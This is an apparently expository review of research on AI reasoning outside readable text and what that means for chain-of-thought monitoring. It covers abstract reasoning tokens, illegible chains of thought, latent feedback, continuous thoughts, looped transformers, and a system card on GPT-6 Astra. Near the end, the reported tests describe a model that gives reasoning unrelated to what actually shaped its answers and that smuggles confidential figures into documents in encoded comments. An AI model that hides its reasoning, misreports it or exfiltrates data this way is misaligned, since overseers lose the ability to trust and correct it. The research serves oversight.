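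On 500 mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% this way. The same model scored 92.6% after comparable training with reasoning in words, and 82.4% before any of this training. With the new tokens, it produced an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the response, compared with 1,671 when it reasoned in words. On AIME 2025, it scored 24.4% with the new tokens and 25.6% with words, but the version with the new tokens produced 3,438 tokens per problem. The abstract chain could contain at most 128 of these, so more than 3,300 must have been in the response, where the model was free to write ordinary text. It may therefore have done much of its reasoning on the hardest problems in words.

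Shuffling the new tokens lowered the score on the 500 problems from 90.6% to 82.8%, roughly the model's starting score, so their order matters. This doesn't prove that the tokens themselves carry the results, because each token, like a dot in a row of dots, also adds a position whose hidden states the model can attend to when it answers, and shuffling changes those states too. But extra positions alone were not enough, since a version trained with identical pause tokens scored only 78.6%.

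During reinforcement learning, one token became far more common than the others, and the token frequencies came to resemble word frequencies in a natural language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses meaningful concepts, but they leave the question of what any token stands for to later work. They suggest that the chains could be useful for monitoring because, unlike hidden reasoning, they form a short record that researchers can analyse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* raises the possibility that an AI monitor might learn to read reasoning that people can't, and this could apply to such a record. Until a monitor does, the record shows a person only that the model computed something. Redwood's rule for opaque serial depth accordingly treats newly invented tokens as unreadable.

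*Token Assorted* (2025) replaces the beginning of a written solution with learned codes, for instance using two codes in place of 32 ordinary tokens, and leaves the rest in words. A reader would therefore miss the beginning of the argument.

### Ordinary words in odd uses

Ramji and his fellow researchers designed their code, but in October 2025, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, seemed to show that models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had drifted into unreadable text without anyone intending it. In the main test of DeepSeek's R1, the model answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the chains scored above 7, where the text was often complete gibberish.

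A second attempt did not reproduce the result for R1. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, used the same code and questions but rented the model from a different hosting company. The average score fell to about 2.3, and no chain scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly. Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but expected the results for Alibaba's models to depend less on the host.

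In the same data, 78% of the first host's answers were wrong on the questions where its chains were least legible, compared with 48% of the second host's answers on the same questions. Gibberish was therefore worse than clear reasoning, but as Jozdien replied, it could still have been better than no reasoning. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jozdien had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Cutting each chain off where the gibberish begins would test more directly whether the gibberish helps. Nostalgebraist suspects that this would do little harm to the model's accuracy, but didn't try it.

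Experiments of this kind may continue to produce conflicting results. A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* expects that some models will write gibberish and ignore it, others will use it even though plain words would work as well, and a few will perform worse without it. Only models in the last group would be reasoning in a language of their own.

The best evidence of drift comes from OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about chains of thought, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text. The discussion also quotes measurements by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which words in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens,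 compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. Those words often made sense in context, so a reader who knew the languages could have followed them.

The participants disagree about whether rewarding correct answers leads to drift by default. One of them, who helped analyse o3's transcripts, thinks it does unless the developer intervenes, and cites DeepSeek, which had to train R1 on readable examples after an earlier version, R1-Zero, produced muddled text. An opponent replies that models from at least eight other developers write something much closer to plain English than o3 does, although several are more capable and some probably had more reinforcement learning. The opponent adds that no observation could count against the theory if an unseen intervention can explain every readable model.

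I think the opponent has the stronger argument, because the one intervention both sides know something about seems to have backfired. The researcher who analysed o3 attributes its endless repetitions to safety training in which OpenAI worked directly on the chain of thought. In transcripts from before that stage, the model already used words in new senses but didn't get stuck in loops.

Companies rarely publish how they trained a model's reasoning, so an auditor can't infer one model's legibility from another's and has to measure it. Auditors usually use a second model as a judge, but this method is not very reliable. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* discusses its limitations and the difficulty of reproducing o3's behaviour in open models. Jozdien later heard that GPT-4o had given some legible chains of reasoning bad scores because they were hard to follow.

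### Text as the only path to the answer

An ordinary model can use the question as well as the chain of thought when it answers, so the answer may depend very little on the chain. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a question and writes a chain of thought of limited length, then has to answer from the chain alone, without access to the question. Training rewards a chain according to how much more probable it makes the correct answer than the untrained model's chain does.

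They compared this with the same training when the question stays visible:

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Chain of thought only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
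| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

Most of the average loss of 3.6 points comes from MMLU. Without it, the loss would be 1.2 points.

Training also changed the text. Before training, the model answered an addition problem by listing the numbers and giving a wrong total, such as 2,314, which is impossible for fifteen numbers below 100. After training, it added the numbers one at a time: 6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133. On ARC-Challenge, deleting or altering parts of the chain lowered the model's score by 25 percentage points more than it lowered the score of the version that could still see the question. Some difference is unavoidable, because the other version can use the question when the chain is damaged.

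The narrowness of the channel doesn't explain why the chains were in English. On GSM8K the model had 100 tokens, or about 1,700 bits, and most answers are numbers that fit into a small fraction of that, so a private code would have fit easily. Viteri and colleagues attribute the English to a training penalty that grows as the model's text departs from what the original model would have written, and to the tendency of training to settle on solutions close to where it started. This is plausible, but their main comparison of training methods doesn't include a version without the penalty.

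To check whether the model was writing in a private code, Viteri and his co-authors gave its chains of thought to other models. The better the chains worked for the model that wrote them, the better they also worked for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a 2019 model much too weak to decipher an elaborate code. This transfer is useful because other models now often read chains of thought to monitor a model or learn from it, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. But a chain that simply stated the answer would help GPT-2 too. Viteri and his co-authors claim only that the text is sufficient to reach the answer. The model could have worked out the answer while reading the question and then written a justification. They also haven't yet tested how well people understand the chains.

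### Whether models use the room they have

If the limit of 16.6 bits per token held models back, training should have taught them to put more information into each token. A commenter on *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* points out that models don't use the easy ways to do this. Another commenter would expect a model limited this way to mix languages and invent words. Chains of thought instead rely on stock phrases and repetition. In one transcript from the debate about o3, the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row.

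The first commenter also found that chains of thought have lower entropy than other text from language models, but this is weak evidence because a token's entropy doesn't measure how much completed computation it passes on. The success of filler tokens is stronger evidence. If meaningless tokens can raise a model's score, part of the benefit of a long chain comes from the extra positions rather than from what the words convey. Even so, a model might do better with denser text.

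Abstract Chain-of-Thought comes closest to directly testing whether the number of bits per token limits reasoning. At 17 bits per token, Qwen3-8B's reasoning and response in words could hold about 28,000 bits per mathematics problem. With the new tokens, they could hold at most 2,400 bits, and the model did almost as well, so the number of bits per token was not what limited it on these problems.

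A much shorter code existed, but ordinary training hadn't found it. When Ramji and his co-authors applied reinforcement learning to reasoning in words, the output grew from 1,522 to 1,671 tokens. When they applied it to the new tokens without the preparatory rounds, the model scored 82.0%, slightly worse than before any training. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* offers the explanation that natural language is a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes away from it make a model worse even if a distant alternative would be better. Models learn from text that works through problems in words, and they have to produce essays and code for people anyway.

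This gives some protection against drift, but not against a developer who wants a model to stop reasoning in natural language. Three preparatory rounds of training on 600,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning, were enough to get an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in a code that nobody can read. It then needed less than a tenth as many tokens on the mathematics problems, which gives a company that pays for every token an obvious reason to try the same.

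The limit may still constrain models on harder problems, where each step depends on large intermediate results. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* argues that even then a developer could pass more information between forward passes while keeping it as text. A small additional network would turn each top-layer vector into several words, and the next forward pass would start from an encoding of those words. Ten tokens per step would carry up to 166 bits. If a vector of 4,096 numbers holds one usable bit per number, matching it would take about 250 tokens per step, or roughly a paragraph. One commenter doubts that the result would stay readable, because human writing contains nothing like a sequence of grouped tokens for a model to learn from. The post's author expects it to read like normal text, since the model would still train on the same objective.

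## Measuring what a wider channel buys

If the limit of 16.6 bits per step holds a model back, the model should improve a great deal when its top-layer hidden state can also return to the first layer. Three groups published tests of this latent feedback between August and November 2026, each comparing it with ordinary transformers.

Wang and colleagues used the most text, up to 400 billion tokens. Their full-bandwidth transformer has 1 billion parameters, 24 layers and a hidden state of 1,536 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the state can hold 24,576 bits, about 1,480 times as much as a token from the model's vocabulary.

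### Joining the hidden state to the token

The full-bandwidth transformer still draws a token at every step and still writes ordinary text. To form the next input, it combines the token's embedding, *e*, with *h*, the top-layer hidden state that produced the token:

input = (*W*_H *h*) ⊙ σ(*W*_G *e*)

*W*_H and *W*_G are square matrices that the model learns in training. The function σ turns each number in *W*_G *e* into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The hidden state therefore supplies the numbers, and the token determines how much each one is scaled down.

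Suppose the invented model has just processed "340" and its top-layer state already contains the total, 408. The program then draws "+". An ordinary model would start its next pass from the embedding of "+" alone. With the gate, one of the numbers that encode 408 might have a value of 2.0, and "+" might set its gate to 0.9, so 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 reaches the first layer. All 48 layers can then use the total, even though the model hasn't written it.

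Wang and colleagues chose this lopsided design because they suspected that a model that added the two vectors could learn to ignore the hidden state. Their smaller experiment didn't support this suspicion, since adding the vectors worked about as well.

In the invented model, the gate's two matrices would add only about 0.35% to the computation for each token. The real model produced text 2.3% more slowly with feedback than without it.

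### The training obstacle

With feedback, the model can't process a position until it has computed the hidden state of the one before. *AI 2027* guessed that this was why companies hadn't built such models. The full-bandwidth transformer trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, so exact training would take 8,192 sequential steps per text.

Wang and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a few passes over the whole text:

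1. The model runs as an ordinary transformer and produces a hidden state at every position.
2. The program shifts these states one position to the right, so that each token meets the state of the token before it. The gate joins the two, and the model processes all positions again in parallel.
3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

In the second pass, the state that position 500 receives from position 499 comes from an ordinary forward pass, so it contains no feedback. In the third pass, the state from position 499 contains feedback from position 498. After *k* passes, a hidden state can affect inputs up to *k* − 1 positions later. Training scores the model's predictions after every pass and uses the errors of later passes to adjust the hidden states of earlier ones.

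Each extra pass takes about as long as an ordinary training step. To save time, the researchers used one pass for the first 75% of training, two for the next 22%, and three for the last 3%. This schedule adds 28% to the computation.

The 3% of batches that used three passes were essential. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when run for more. With the three-pass batches included, a model trained on 200 billion tokens stayed stable for 1,000 passes. At 400 billion tokens, a model trained on the same mixture became unstable again. One remedy was to use three passes throughout the last quarter of training, which raises the extra compute to 50%. The researchers don't know why three passes are enough.

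For pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, the obstacle has thus shrunk to an overhead of 28% to 50% at this scale. Reinforcement learning is less settled. It often requires the probability that the current model assigns to text generated by an earlier version, and with feedback, calculating this exactly again takes one step per token. Three parallel passes approximated these probabilities well, but Wang and colleagues haven't yet trained a model using this approximation.

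### Scores with the channel shut and open

After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on longer texts and on instructions. They then tested the same weights with the channel shut, so that only tokens went back to the first layer, and with the channel open. In a third mode, the model also read the question a second time with feedback. These are the scores of the model that had trained on 200 billion tokens, next to those of ordinary models:

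| Test | Shut | Open | Open, question read twice | Ordinary, 200 billion tokens | Ordinary, 400 billion | Ordinary, 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.5% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 62.9% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 43.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.5% | 45.1% | 45.9% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.4% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

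Making the channel 1,480 times as wide raised the model's scores on all four tests and brought them close to those of an ordinary model trained on twice as much text. But the gains were small. On MATH-500, the gain was 1.8 percentage points, or nine problems out of 500. Doubling the ordinary model's training text from 200 to 400 billion tokens raised its score on every test by more than widening the channel did.

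At 400 billion tokens, the model trained on the lower-compute mixture scored 45.4% on MATH-500 with the channel open, down from 46.0% with it closed. Chance alone could explain this three-problem difference, although feedback had also failed to help consistently on MATH-500 before instruction tuning, mainly in the larger runs. When the model also read the question twice, its score with the channel open rose to 48.4%. For the model trained with three passes throughout the last quarter of training, opening the channel raised the score from 45.4% to 49.0%.

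The open channel also shortened the reasoning for a while. Before instruction tuning, the researchers asked a model for the last nonzero digit of 137/500. It answered correctly, 4, in both conditions, but it did a long division of more than 326 tokens with the channel shut and wrote 137/500 = 0.274 straight away with it open. One would expect this if the hidden state can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write down.

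The effect weakened after instruction tuning, or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples caused this, because ordinary models or people wrote them one step at a time and the new model learned to imitate their length. They suggest training the model on its own answers instead, but haven't tried it. If they are right, the length of a model's chain of thought depends partly on the examples it learned from, so a long chain doesn't prove that the model needed all of it.

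### Why the shut channel is an imperfect control

Comparing the same weights with the feedback channel open and shut rules out differences in training as the cause of any performance gap. It doesn't show how much better the model is than one trained without feedback, because training with feedback also changes how the model behaves when the channel is shut.

The gain from opening the channel could understate or overstate the benefit. The additional passes might improve the model in general, even with the channel shut. In that condition, the 200-billion-token model scored 42.5% on HumanEval, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary model that had seen the same amount of text, so the gain from opening the channel leaves out part of the benefit. But a model might also come to rely on feedback and do worse without it, in which case the gain would overstate the benefit.

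Xiong and colleagues found the second pattern when they trained a full-bandwidth model on top of a different transformer. They measured its loss, the average surprise at the correct next token, on text that followed a 1,024-token prompt. Lower loss is better, and it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.9660, while the full-bandwidth model had 1.9704 with the channel shut and 1.9621 with it open. With the channel open, the full-bandwidth model therefore improved on the ordinary model by only 0.0039 nats, less than half the 0.0083 nats that a comparison between open and shut would suggest.

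Their version was trained without a part of the original training that prepares a model for the switch from a plain prompt to an answer with feedback, so this is a hard case for it. When the model also processed the prompt with feedback, its loss fell to 1.9522, and about three quarters of the reduction remained in the comparison with the ordinary model.

Feedback carries information to the first layer. Wang and colleagues gave a model short programs that set a value to 0 or 1 and then ran through many irrelevant updates. Under ordinary processing, a simple classifier that read only the first layer's input at the final token did no better than chance at identifying the value. With feedback from the previous token, the classifier was right every time. The matrix *W*_H also lets through 1,530 of the hidden state's 1,536 independent directions. The researchers point out that reading a value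 from a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it, which only the test scores can show.

### A teacher that supplies the hidden states

Tirosh and colleagues avoid the repeated passes. In their method, LIFT (September 2026), a trained language model acts as a teacher. It reads the training text in parallel and records its probabilities for the next token at every position. The new model receives these probabilities along with the tokens and learns to predict both the next token and the teacher's next set of probabilities. Because these inputs all exist in advance, the new model can train on every position at once. Near the end of training, it switches to its own probabilities and no longer needs the teacher.

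LIFT feeds back the 1,024 most likely tokens with their probabilities instead of the hidden state. The model converts these into a weighted average of token embeddings. LIFT uses probabilities because each one refers to the same token in any two models that share a vocabulary, whereas the numbers in their hidden states have no common meaning.

The test of LIFT on the five cups used two-layer models that had to name the final arrangement without writing anything first. Random guessing would be right once in 120 attempts on average.

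An ordinary transformer solved lists of up to 6 steps but did no better than chance from 12 steps on, even after eight times as much training. A LIFT model trained slowly, one position at a time, solved every length up to 16, the longest in its training data. A second LIFT model, with this recurrent model as its teacher, could train in parallel and took an eighth as many training steps. It reached 96% on lists of 32 steps and 65% on lists of 64, both well beyond the lengths it had trained on.

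Even a weak teacher helped. When trained on the probabilities of an ordinary transformer that scored 3% at 12 steps, the new model scored 100% at that length and solved half the lists of 16. It failed on longer lists.

The gain comes from having a route back to the first layer while the model reads, not from the width of the channel, since an arrangement of five cups takes only 6.9 bits. An ordinary model has no such route while reading, because the next token of the prompt is already fixed. LIFT can update its arrangement after every instruction in the prompt. For an auditor, this means latent feedback could let a model do long serial calculations before it writes its first word, provided it reads the prompt one token at a time.

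On ordinary language, the gains were much smaller. These are the results for models with 1 billion parameters, where perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain:

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity (lower is better) | Multiple-choice questions | Questions with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 107 billion | 18.81 | 52.5% | 35.0% |
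| LIFT with the channel shut | 107 billion | 19.62 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary, same text | 107 billion | 19.79 | 50.5% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary, same computation | 152 billion | 19.17 | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary, taught by the same teacher | 107 billion | 19.40 | 52.0% | 34.8% |

A teacher can improve a model even if the model has no extra channel, so Tirosh and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer to imitate the teacher's probabilities (last row). It came within half a percentage point of LIFT on both kinds of question, and at this size it did slightly better on sums of single-digit numbers. Most of the improvement in the question scores thus comes from the teacher, while the channel accounts for more of the improvement in perplexity. Each model of this size was trained only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

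The same researchers built their own version of the full-bandwidth transformer because the original code wasn't yet available. At 135 million parameters and with equal computation, their version had a perplexity of 18.58, compared with 18.02 for an ordinary transformer and 18.04 for LIFT. It beat the ordinary model only on arithmetic. This shows that a small ordinary model can make better use of the same computation, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' results, because their models are much larger and trained on far more text.

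### Reading from every layer

Attention Latent Feedback, which Xiong and colleagues published in November 2026, gives information more routes from one position to the next than the other two designs do. Every layer can read the previous position's results from the same layer and all the layers above it. In the invented model, if layer 30 had computed 408 at one position, layer 5 could use it at the next. Each layer learns which depths to give the most weight, and the top-layer state also enters the next position's input, as it does in the full-bandwidth transformer.

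The experiments used three models with 1.6 to 4.0 billion parameters, only a small fraction of which are active for each token. The new routes lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats, so the models gave the correct next token a probability about 2% higher on average. On seventeen tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics, the largest model's average rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. The full-bandwidth design reached 46.3% on the same model.

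An ordinary model needed 1.38 times as much text to reach the same loss as the model trained with feedback. Training with feedback takes about 25% more computation, so the net saving in training computation was roughly 10%. A developer who is free to build a larger model can do about as well by using that extra 25% to train a larger ordinary one. Feedback seems most attractive to a developer who is short of good text or wants to keep the model small, since it adds only about 1% to the computation for each token the finished model produces.

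When the state after only one layer was fed back, the best choice was layer 7 of 8 in one model and layer 8 of 10 in another, rather than the top layer. This makes sense because the top layer specialises in predicting the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway.

With all the routes open, the layers gave most weight to results from their own depth and the two layers or so above. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average over these nearby results kept 89% to 94% of the gain. So the models mainly used the new routes to pick up slightly more advanced versions of what they were already computing, and made little use of routes from the top layers to the bottom ones.

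These tests only measured the probability that the models assigned to existing answers, so none of them required the models to reason at length. A wide channel may matter more in long reasoning, and experiments on continuous thoughts test this more directly.

### Continuous thoughts that models don't use

Coconut, a method from 2024, goes further than the full-bandwidth transformer. The model feeds back its hidden state, a vector called a continuous thought, without a token and returns to words only for the answer. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with these vectors in stages.

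Later experiments tested whether the vectors affect the models' answers. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with made-up categories that end in questions such as "Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?". Solving them means searching through a network of links, the kind of task for which Zhu and colleagues proved that vectors can save many steps. The researchers deleted all the continuous thoughts and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers. The predictions changed by at most 1.0%, both in GPT-2 and in three sizes of a newer model, SmolLM2, so the models evidently answered without the search.

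*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, July 2026) reported a similar result for chess. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to think in vectors before naming a move and then rewarded it for legal and strong moves. The moves got no stronger, but the share that were legal rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words.

He then replaced all the vectors with one fixed vector, which made no difference. Adding random noise also made no difference, and removing the vectors made the model play slightly worse. Only replacing them with exact zeros did serious damage, cutting the share of legal moves to 9%, probably because the model had never seen such inputs. A fixed vector contains no information about the board position, so the model can't have been relying on the vectors' content. Kshirsagar concludes that the training improved the model's weights and that the vectors contribute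 almost nothing when it plays.

Checking whether a chess move is legal may take so little reasoning that a model doesn't need a scratchpad, so the chess result doesn't show that vectors would go unused on harder tasks. It also comes from one model and one researcher. But it is consistent with the results of two other attempts Kshirsagar cites, in which reinforcement learning failed to improve models that reason in vectors. In one of them, the training method worked by making useful written steps more likely, so it had nothing to adjust in a model that writes no steps.

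Continuous thoughts may also lose what earlier ones contained. *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* (2026) compared the vectors in successive rounds of reasoning by GPT-2. By the sixth round, cosine similarity to the first vector had fallen to 0.126, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, Coconut scored 10.4% and written reasoning scored 11.0%. On ProsQA, Coconut's score dropped from 95% to 92% when the last written step was removed. Adding a separate memory that persists from round to round raised Coconut's scores to 14.0% on HotpotQA and 96% on ProsQA.

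The drop in similarity does not establish the paper's claim that 87% of the information is lost. A vector can point in a new direction and still encode the same facts, and attention can read the earlier vectors at their own positions. The gain from the added memory is better evidence that some information was lost, though it comes from a single training run of a small, old model.

Poor training could explain many of these failures. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, show that an ordinary model's hidden states differ greatly in their statistics from the token embeddings that its first layers have learned to read. Their method turns each state into a weighted average of embeddings and gives the model a target for every vector, instead of judging only the final answer. On six sets of mathematics problems, they report reasoning chains 2.7 to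 5.5 times shorter than written ones and better results than ordinary training on written solutions. If this holds up, the null results are better evidence of how hard it is to teach a model to use a wide channel than of what the channel could do.

### Replaying 420 steps in three passes

The full-bandwidth transformer offers an unusual way to check how much a model uses its channel. Suppose a user returns to an old conversation and the company has stored only the text. The program has to rebuild the key-value cache before it can continue. An ordinary model can do this in one parallel pass, but a model with feedback needs one step per token to rebuild the cache exactly.

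As a shortcut, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the caches for four solutions to MATH-500 problems with the same parallel passes they use in training. The model had written these solutions with the channel open, and they averaged 420 tokens. After three passes, the keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the model's most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. A fourth pass reduced the difference to 1.1%, and further passes hardly helped. A difference of about 1% remained even when they supplied the original hidden states, because computers round differently when they process positions in parallel.

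Writing the solution took 420 passes through 24 layers, so the longest possible chain of operations ran through 10,080 layers. Three parallel passes allow a chain of only 72 layers. If the model had built up a long calculation in its hidden states, with each step depending on the last, three passes should have got it wrong. For example, if it had been tracking the five cups without writing anything down, the replay would have produced the wrong arrangement unless the layers merged the instructions in pairs. The arrangement after 400 instructions depends on all 400, but three passes carry a hidden state forward by only two positions.

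This suggests that the trained model uses very little of the serial depth the channel makes available. The conclusion is an inference from the replay, which the researchers present only as a convenient way to restore a cache. It applies only to work done outside the text, because the replay includes all the tokens and so every result the model wrote down. The model seems to do its long calculations in words and to use the hidden state for small additions from the last few steps.

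Four solutions are little evidence for this. They contain about 1,680 positions in total, so 99.88% means roughly two predictions differed. An average error of 1% could also hide a weak signal that travels much further than two positions. Xiong and colleagues provide some broader support. They ran up to 32 passes over a large collection of existing text, using both their own design and the full-bandwidth one, and the loss settled after a few passes in both cases. But predicting existing text depends less on keeping a calculation going than solving a problem does.

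The training methods may explain the result. The full-bandwidth transformer ran at most three passes during pretraining, so it was never rewarded for using a chain of feedback longer than two steps, and the researchers chose the mixture of passes that made the hidden states settle. The LIFT model that was trained one position at a time learned to carry an arrangement through 16 dependent steps, and its student managed 32 in most cases. A developer who used sequential training, or a teacher already trained that way, might therefore get a model that needs far more than three passes.

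## Judging a new architecture

Few outside evaluators could repeat the replay test, because they would need to run the model and record its hidden states. A description of the architecture is easier to get, and from it an evaluator can work out how long a model could reason between readable steps:

1. Find every route that takes results from a late layer to an earlier one. It may lead to the next token, the next loop, a later conversation or another copy of the model.
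2. Check whether the route passes through ordinary text, meaning tokens that got their meaning from human writing and that the model still treats as text.
3. Where a route bypasses text, count how many forward passes it can link in a row. Multiply the depth of one pass by the highest such number.

An architecture avoids the token bottleneck if it has even one route between steps that bypasses text. Redwood Research points out that this is true even if the model also writes a token at every step. The full-bandwidth transformer writes these tokens, but it also passes its hidden state from each step to the next, so a chain of operations can run from the first step to the last without going through text.

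One pass of the invented model has a depth of 3,936, which gives these results:

| Design | Passes between readable steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3,936 |
| All layers looped twice | 2 | about 7,900 |
| Latent feedback over 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | about 3.9 million |

The last figure is an upper bound that a real model might never approach, as the replay test suggests for the full-bandwidth transformer.

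A developer can change the number of loops or latent steps after training, so the same model can have several depths. Redwood Research expects the greatest depth used in practice to matter most, but also wants to know the greatest depth at which the model still performs well.

### Designs that are harder to place

State-space layers, which Mamba models use in place of attention, pass a running summary from each position to the next. This only resembles feedback, because the summary never passes to a lower layer and a computer can merge the updates in pairs, as it can with the cup instructions. For 100,000 tokens, merging takes about 17 rounds instead of 100,000 steps, so Redwood Research counts the increase in depth as moderate.

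Researchers disagree about whether a blend of several likely tokens counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it does, but Redwood Research disagrees because the model's training on text included no such inputs. Over 1,000 steps, the invented model would have a depth of 3,936 if blends count as readable and 3.9 million if they don't.

For text diffusion, the depth depends on what one draft passes to the next. If a draft passes only tokens, as in LLaDA and Dream, the depth is a single pass. Redwood Research suspects, though, that people will find these drafts much harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. If a draft also passes vectors, as in Google's DiffusionGemma, every round of revision adds another pass. Some Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode, but Redwood Research expects this to work less well as models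 grow.

Each stored vector memory in a chain adds a pass. If the invented model saved a vector at the end of each conversation and read it in the next, 50 conversations would allow 50 × 3,936 = 196,800 operations in a row without any text between them. Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to models that adjust their own weights while they answer, because each adjustment can carry information from the last layer back to the first.

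An evaluator should also ask which other models' output a model was trained on. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on the output of a much deeper one might pick up skills it couldn't have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. An evaluator couldn't infer such skills from the shallow model's depth.

### What a loop changes

Astral Codex Ten illustrates looping with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is effectively eight layers deep. The invented model could reach an effective 96 layers by running all 48 of its layers twice, or by running the middle 24 three times and the 12 on either side once. Either way, the depth is 7,872, the same as with 96 ordinary layers.

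The model finishes all its loops before it draws a token, so the token bottleneck remains between passes. In the earlier example, the model had to write "408" between multiplying 17 by 24 and finding the remainder after division by 7. If it runs its layers twice, it can carry the product from the top of the first loop into the second and write only the remainder, 2, so the reader no longer sees 408. But after the second loop, the model still discards its top-layer state and begins the next pass with at most 16.6 bits from the new token. A calculation that needs 1,000 layers in a row would take 11 passes instead of 21, with a written token between passes.

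If each loop has its own entries in the key-value cache, the cache doesn't remove this limit. The first loop at a new position can read only what the first loop stored at earlier positions, and results still can't pass from a later loop to an earlier one.

Separate entries for each loop double the size of the cache, however, and a developer might save memory by keeping only the last loop's entries. The first loop at each new position would then read results that the second loop had produced at earlier positions. Information could then pass from late layers to early ones, and the longest unreadable chain could grow by 48 layers with every token. Over 1,000 tokens, the depth would be about the same as with latent feedback, although the developer could still truthfully describe the model as looped twice. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the cache stores as well as how many loops the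 model runs.

### What OpenAI and the press have said about GPT-6 Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. Hashim notes that the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The article compared the design to that of Huginn, a looped research model from 2025, and reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the loops as covering only part of the model's architecture. None of these accounts gives the number of loops.

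OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki answered within hours that the depth of all the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses loops, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that it hadn't come. His statement and The Information's can both be true if by "recurrent" he meant a model that passes vectors from one token to the next.

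Pachocki's figure limits the total depth but doesn't specify the number of loops. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers, a number Astral Codex Ten made up as an example. Astra could then have up to 240, which it might reach by running 120 layers twice or 60 layers four times. Outsiders who estimate two to four loops are using similar reasoning. The figure also describes only how OpenAI runs its models now, so it doesn't rule out that OpenAI has trained Astra to work with more loops than it currently uses.

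### What the system card reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days after the news report and documents a substantial fall in monitorability. In the standard tests, a second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor's score depended on both catching the behaviour and avoiding false reports of it.

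Astra's chain of thought was less informative to the monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. This was mostly because Astra's chains were shorter, often left out the evidence, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer chains, the difference mostly disappeared. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one of health questions, where something in the prompt had changed Astra's answers but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that influence.

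A monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but a monitor that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra. In at least one test, the actions-only monitor did better with Astra because Astra was clumsier. Both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them more cleverly.

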